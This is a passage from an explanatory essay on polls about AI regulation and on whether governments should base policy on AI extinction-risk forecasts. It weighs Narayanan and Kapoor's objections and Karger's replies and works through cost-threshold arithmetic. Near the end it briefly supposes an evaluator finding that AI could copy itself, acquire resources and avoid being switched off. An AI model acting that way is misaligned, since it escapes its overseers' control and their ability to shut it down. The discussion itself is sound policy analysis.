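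Many more people support rules for AI than expect it to cause a catastrophe. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 91 percent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails. These figures probably overstate how many people would support a particular law, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing and "safety standards" is a vague term.

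The available answers also matter when polls ask how far to slow AI development. Politico offered a choice between pausing development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing for the sake of its benefits; 48 percent chose the pause and 31 percent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Politico's poll gave people who wanted a slowdown only the choice between pausing and continuing, and many of them probably chose the pause. Campaigners who cite the 48 percent as support for a complete halt are likely counting these people.

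People can evidently believe an AI leader's warning is sincere and still not want that leader to be in charge. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, and 26 percent thought they were marketing their products. Yet 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those same leaders.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

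If a change of format can divide an estimate by 600,000, a government might reasonably ignore such estimates altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued for roughly this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments using forecasts to justify burdensome measures, such as restrictions on releasing AI models that anyone can download, but not to researchers or companies making forecasts. They argue that a state owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, and that a guessed number doesn't provide one.

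A forecaster can justify a probability with past frequencies, a tested theory or personal judgment. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction from AI has ever happened. An astronomer can combine records of thousands of small asteroid impacts with a physical theory to estimate how often a large one will strike, but no such theory describes how AI and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of AI experts gave AI extinction a probability of 12 percent or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave it a probability close to zero. The participants' written explanations contained a lot of speculation and hardly any quantitative models.

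Forecasters sometimes cite their record as a reason to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this record may not reveal whether they exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent, so she would report a one-in-a-million danger as one in 100. If the two predict separate sets of events whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, identifying the better forecaster would take around a hundred million predictions under one common scoring method and around a trillion under another, far more than a person could make in a lifetime.

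This is a clever argument, but it depends on testing people mostly with ordinary events. Suppose both forecasters predict the same 500 rare events, each with a true probability of 1 in 10,000. The cautious one says 1 percent for each, so about five should happen. If she were right, the chance of none happening would be

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$$

In fact there is a 95 percent chance that none will happen, and her exaggeration will then be obvious. Karger's team has begun experiments along these lines, using events with known frequencies. The experiments could show which formats produce accurate answers about rare events, but not that anyone is good at predicting extinction from AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the lack of similar events still holds.

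They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles giving a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Some scoring rules also make it safer to guess too high, because they give an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. These are good reasons to suspect a bias, but they don't show how large it is, and other pressures lower the estimates, such as the fear for their careers that long kept researchers from mentioning extinction at all. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well, and that both had underestimated AI progress.

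Defenders of forecasting reply that a government can't avoid assuming some probability. In Karger's view, legislators who hold a hearing on extinction already assume that the risk is large enough to be worth their time, and stating a number lets other people say where they disagree. Doing nothing involves an assumption too. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster is above

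$$\frac{10 \text{ billion}}{0.5 \times 100 \text{ trillion}} = \frac{1}{5{,}000}$$

A government that rejects this rule because of its cost is acting as if the probability were lower than that, even if no official states a figure.

Whether the disagreement between experts and superforecasters matters depends on the policy. Their median estimates, 3 percent and 0.38 percent, are both far above the threshold of 1 in 5,000, so either would justify this rule. Of the college graduates' answers, 2 percent would justify it but 1 in 30 million would not. A ban on advanced AI would cost vastly more, so its threshold would be higher, and the experts' and superforecasters' estimates might well fall on opposite sides of it.

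Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates. This is good advice for cheap measures, but somebody still has to choose the range, and excluding 10 percent or one in a million is itself a forecast. Their demand for reasons is the more important part of the argument. An official who forbids a company to release a model should be able to say what she expects to happen and why. It is not enough to cite a median expert estimate of 5 percent when a slightly different question produces a median of 10 percent.

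Estimates may be more useful for showing what would change people's minds. The skeptics in Karger's group of 22 said they would raise their risk estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent if an independent evaluator such as METR concluded that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at about 1 percent. The finding would also make the worried group more worried, so a government could agree with both groups in advance on how to respond, even though their estimates differed by a factor of 250.
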